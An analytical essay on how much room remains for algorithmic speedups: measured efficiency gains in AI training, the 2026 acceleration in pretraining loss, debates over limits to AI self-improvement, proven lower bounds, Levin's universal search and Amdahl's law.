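Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made training more efficient. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and found that most saved less than half of the computation. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, much less than the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the separate gains.

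The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers was different because its benefit grew with the amount of computation. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Switching to a Transformer is therefore like switching to an algorithm with a smaller exponent in its running time.

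Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the amount of computation used for leading models in 2023. They estimated that training had become about 3,360 times more efficient since 2012, or a factor of 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

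The measured rate also depends on which older method is the baseline. Some Transformers use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. If developers train these models with more computation each year, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The measured rate is zero when the baseline is ordinary Transformers, because the advantage over them stays at about twofold.

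Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but points out that the experiments were small and that the results for 2023 extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and better data would explain this more easily than scale would. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that the rate of progress is the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test that assumption.

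*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that scale matters much less when a company compares its methods with those it used a year earlier. In the paper's made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had tested the new methods with 10^25 operations, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The larger training run therefore exaggerates the gain slightly. Companies would have to publish results from such tests to show whether the real difference is this small.

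### The acceleration of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes tracking progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Pachocki published these losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used 13 of the models to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times faster after that.

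Loss can fall because of better algorithms, better data or more computation, so this acceleration doesn't show that algorithms are improving seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that part of the acceleration may have been a one-off catch-up. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in 2026 it may have applied the research accumulated over that time and a large increase in computation within a few months.

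In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Epoch AI considers progress in that stage one of the main open questions because developers have published too little data to estimate a trend.

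## How much of the gap a superintelligence could close

Past rates of improvement don't show how much improvement is left. A superintelligence might find better algorithms far faster than people, but it couldn't beat a true lower bound. Its gains would depend on how far today's methods are from the best possible ones, and on how much of the work people care about is computation.

### Naam's argument and Gwern's reply

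Ramez Naam argues that AI can't improve itself very far because designing minds gets harder too quickly. In a passage that Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam supposes that the difficulty grows as the square of the new mind's intelligence. He concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The figure is apparently √2 divided by 2.)

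Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100% as intelligent. Naam also holds computation fixed. If each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much computation, a millionfold increase still allows about ten doublings. Improvement that eventually stops still matters if it stops well above the human level.

Naam's point is one version of a longer argument. Gwern reconstructs its steps and thinks that each is doubtful or false. The argument is that important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It therefore earns only slightly greater rewards, which have only small long-term consequences. But chess and Go are very hard in their generalised forms, and programs still beat every human player on standard boards. An agent can also change a problem instead of solving it. For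 example, lines painted on a warehouse floor can guide a robot that navigates badly.

Small advantages can also have large effects. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2882, and Gwern gives the best program of 2016 a rating of 3358. The rating formula predicts that the program would score 94% of the points against Carlsen. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

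Being slightly better is worth more in a contest, because the winner takes everything. Most uses of algorithms aren't contests, and a factory that uses 1% less fuel spends 1% less on fuel. But competition between firms can also magnify the value of small improvements. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue. If a company spends 60% of its revenue on transport and keeps 3% as profit, better route planning that cut transport costs by 2% would raise its profit by 40%.

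The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance. But an AI may need to solve only one instance, and that instance may have some regularity the AI can use. The AI may also find a way to avoid the problem altogether.

Complexity theory is a poor guide when the instances have structure that an algorithm can exploit, but it is useful when they have none. Even after decades of work, the best solvers still fail on some random 3-SAT formulas with several hundred variables, and an engineer who recognises such a problem knows to try something else.

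### The case that little room is left

Sceptics of rapid self-improvement argue that an AI trying to speed up its own software would find many basic routines already close to their limits, which is a better argument than P ≠ NP alone. They cite, for example, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for which the best algorithms take near-linear time. Other parts of the job, such as laying out circuits and allocating memory, involve NP-hard problems. An AI might research factoring for thousands of hours and end up with a difficult proof that the present sieves are nearly optimal.

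Linear programming is a poor example of a routine with little room left for improvement, though it has been cited as one. Moving the work to graphics processors has since cut the time to solve one very large linear program from 16 hours to 15 minutes. Engineers already use good approximate answers for the NP-hard parts of chip design, and an AI could do the same.

The argument's main weakness is its choice of routines. The abilities that would make a superintelligence powerful are learning, planning and invention, and nobody has proved that today's methods for these are near any limit. People are much better than existing software at some of these tasks, which suggests that the software still has room to improve, but we can't infer from this how quickly anyone could find the improvements.

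One commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that intelligence eventually comes down to trying possibilities, so a combinatorial explosion would limit it. A reply gives the example of engines and computer chips, which would take an enormous number of attempts to design by blind trial and error. Engineers need few attempts because they understand how the parts work. The example shows that intelligence can avoid a great deal of searching, though not that it can always do so.

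### Where the headroom is

For each problem, the table shows the largest speedup over a common method that wouldn't contradict the best proven lower bound. The speedup is measured in comparisons for sorting and in multiplications for matrix multiplication. The other figures ignore constant factors.

| Problem | Size | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by comparisons | 1 million items | 1.025 |
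| Shortest paths, no negative weights | 34 million points | 9 |
| Matrix multiplication | 10,000 by 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Linear programming | 10,000 variables | 500,000 |
| Integer factoring | 2,048 bits | 2 × 10^28 |

Merge sort needs at most 18.95 million comparisons to sort a million items, and any method that sorts only by comparing items needs at least 18.49 million for some starting order. A superintelligence could therefore reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by at most 2.5%. It could still write a faster sorting program by using the digits of the items, moving less data, or arranging for the data to arrive in order.

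Closing the last part of a gap may speed up computation very little. In November 2026, an AI model largely devised a linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, solving a problem that Aaronson notes had been open for decades. The previous method took n·α(n) steps, where α(n) is the inverse of an extremely fast-growing function and is at most about 4 for any network that could exist. If constant factors are equal, the new algorithm is therefore at most about four times faster.

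For matrix multiplication and linear programming, the proven bounds leave room for large gains at the sizes people use. A superintelligence could find methods with both a low exponent and small constants. But doing fewer operations doesn't always save time, and standard libraries don't use Strassen's method because it moves too much data. A superintelligence could also design the chip and the algorithm together to reduce data movement.

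For NP-hard problems, the room for a faster solver can differ from the room for a better answer. Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 cities that researchers had found by 2007 and proved to be within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so even a superintelligence couldn't shorten it by more than about 3,600 kilometres, though it could look for a faster way to find such tours. Other NP-hard problems may have more room for better answers. The proven worst-case guarantee for vertex cover is only a factor of two, and we can infer little about typical inputs from the limits on improving such guarantees.

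The possible speedup is largest for cryptographic problems, but their designers try to remove every regularity an attacker could use. Without one, even an attack a billion times faster than trying every key would take about 11,000 years to break a 128-bit key at 10^18 trials a second. Finding an unsuspected regularity can reduce an attack to hours, as it did for SIKE. On 25 November 2026, Aaronson predicted that AI would find algorithms that break some cryptosystems now in use. Ten days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their unnamed weaknesses.

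A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* expects some ciphers to resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would protect anyone. Even if no algorithm can break a cipher, an attacker may still be able to get into the system that uses it by other means. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around encryption, including stealing keys, planting hardware and exploiting bugs in commonly used programs.

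### Levin's universal search

All these comparisons are for particular input sizes, because the growth rate of running time can be a misleading measure of how much faster algorithms could get. The clearest example is an algorithm Leonid Levin published in 1973, which finds solutions to any NP problem and is already as fast as any algorithm can be, up to a constant factor.

Levin's method runs every possible program at once and gives shorter programs more time. A program ℓ bits long gets about one step in every 2^ℓ. The method checks each proposed solution that a program outputs and stops when one is correct. If some ℓ-bit program finds a solution in t steps, including the time to check it, Levin's method finds one in about 2^ℓ × t steps. This holds even if nobody knows which program that is or has proved that it works.

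The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the input, so O notation omits it. If P = NP, Levin's method already solves every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, though it never stops on a formula that has no solution. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026, including Anthropic's, count a formula's solutions, and a program can use these counts to find a solution by fixing one variable at a time. Although nobody knew it, Levin's method has therefore been able to solve satisfiable 3-SAT formulas in 2^o(n) steps since 1973.

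Levin's method is useless in practice because its constant factor is so large. If the best program were only 30 bits long, the method would take about a billion times as long as that program. For a 100-kilobyte solver (800,000 bits), the factor has about 240,000 digits.

No algorithm for finding NP solutions can therefore beat Levin's method asymptotically by more than a constant factor, which complexity theory usually counts as no improvement. Yet nearly all the practical progress in satisfiability solvers came after Levin published his method in 1973. A superintelligence that discovered the best possible solver would also improve on the method only by a constant factor, but that factor is so large that the solver could answer in a second a problem that would take Levin's method billions of years.

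In 2002 Marcus Hutter extended the idea to problems whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, then runs the fastest program it has found. It takes at most about five times as long as any program that has such a proof, apart from the time needed to compute the proven bound and an additive constant. That constant is again enormous, because it includes the time spent searching for the proof. A superintelligence could help by finding the right program without such a search.

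### Problems with no best algorithm

Some problems have no least possible running time, even as a rate of growth. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, however large a speedup we choose, there is a computable yes-or-no problem for which every program can be sped up by that much on all but finitely many inputs. For one such problem, whenever a program takes T steps, another takes at most log T steps, with the same finite exceptions. This also applies to the faster program, so the improvements never end.

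Such a problem has no single value for headroom across all input sizes, because no one program is best for all of them, though a large enough table of answers works at any fixed size. Blum constructed these problems by diagonalization, and nobody has found a useful one. Blum's theorem also gives no general method for finding the faster programs, so an AI couldn't rely on it for endless speedups. Levin's result rules out such speedups for finding and checking NP solutions, since no program can beat his method by more than a constant factor.

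### What AI found in 2026

In 2026, AI systems found faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and 3-SAT. They also proved that the matrix multiplication exponent is at least 9/4 and that the permanent has no small arithmetic circuits. Systems with greater mathematical ability can therefore find new speedups and also prove that some of the speedups people hoped for are impossible.

The new algorithms for those three problems are galactic. 凤凰网 pointed out that the matrix bound won't directly make existing graphics processors faster. The practical gains of 2026 came from engineering, such as the specialised satisfiability solvers and the programs that set factoring records. This may partly reflect what the companies asked for, since OpenAI was testing its model on famous open problems in mathematics, most of which aren't about useful software.

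OpenAI's October release gives the best available measure of how often such attempts succeed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the resulting papers covered 372 of them, or 9.3%.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model had tried. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems the company chooses.

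A failure in this test is only weak evidence that no better algorithm exists. Suppose better algorithms exist for half of the problems, and the system finds one in ten of them. If the system fails on a problem, the probability that a better algorithm exists for it falls only from 50% to 47%.

The model also used little computation per problem compared with the Navier–Stokes project, which cost millions of dollars. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. That average covers only the successes, but if each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per solved problem. A better model, or the same one with more computation, would probably have solved some of the other 3,600 problems.

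A count of results also doesn't show how much they differ in importance. The collection had grown only from 722 papers to 730 by 25 November, according to 凤凰网, but the additions included the matrix lower bound.

Fortnow thinks none of the October results brought P versus NP closer to a solution. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The year's results overturned much of what theorists had assumed about exponents, but he still considers P ≠ NP, the main barrier to fast exact algorithms, about as likely as before.

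### How far AI training is from its limits

For an AI that improves itself, the most important algorithm is the one that trains it. A training method must at least read its data, which gives a trivial lower bound on the number of operations it needs. If a model learns from 10^13 words in a run of 10^26 operations, this bound allows a speedup of up to a factor of 10^13. As with factoring, the figure is this large mostly because no one has proven a better lower bound.

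The human brain gives an idea of what is possible. In 2020 the researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match its abilities, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that comes to 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the training run in the example. Across the plausible range, the saving in computation runs from none to a factor of 10,000. The comparison is loose, because a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a language model reads far more than any person could.

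*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the algorithms behind human reasoning can't be too complicated to discover, since evolution found them by mutation and fitted them into a litre of tissue that runs on about 10 watts. A commenter objects that evolution had a vast amount of physical "computation" to work with. Both points are reasonable, because the brain proves that an efficient method exists, but finding it could still take a lot of computation.

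The brain's efficiency isn't necessarily the limit either. Epoch AI guessed that training becomes about ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap with human learning would close in two years. Training would then either become more efficient than human learning or stop improving so quickly, and no theorem establishes which.

The same post predicts that the main bottleneck in AI research will be the time researchers need to think up, build and run experiments, and that computing power and data won't limit progress much. One commenter disagrees and expects hardware to remain the bottleneck. If the commenter is right, an AI that thinks much faster than people may still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

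### When computation is only part of the task

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl warned against expecting too much from parallel processors, using a calculation that applies equally to better algorithms. If a computation takes up a share p of a task's time, and a new algorithm makes that computation s times faster, the whole task becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose a ten-hour task includes three hours of computation that a new algorithm speeds up. Even if the algorithm cuts those three hours to zero, the other seven remain, so the whole task runs only 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

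| Share of time on the improved computation | Overall speedup if it is 10 times faster | Overall speedup if it is free |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula also limits how much a faster algorithm can help. The lower bound for 10,000-by-10,000 matrices leaves room for a 2,000-fold saving in multiplications, but a program that spends 90% of its time multiplying matrices would still run at most ten times faster unless someone also sped up the rest. A superintelligence could work on the rest of the program too, but some tasks include steps that aren't software. Crops take months to grow, and researchers running a clinical trial have to wait to see whether patients recover.

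The usual reply is that people do more computation when it gets faster. A delivery company that plans its routes once a night because planning takes hours could replan after every order if planning took a second. John Gustafson made this point about Amdahl's calculation in 1988. If the ten-hour task still takes ten hours, a computer 1,000 times faster can do 1,000 times as much calculation in its three hours.

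How much the extra calculation helps depends on the problem. Making a weather model's grid twice as fine in all three dimensions also requires time steps half as long, so the model takes 16 times as much work. A thousandfold speedup makes the grid only about 5.6 times finer. The same speedup lets an exhaustive search over true and false values handle only about ten more variables. It would shorten a billion-year attack on a code to a million years, which is still useless, but it would shorten a three-year attack to about a day.
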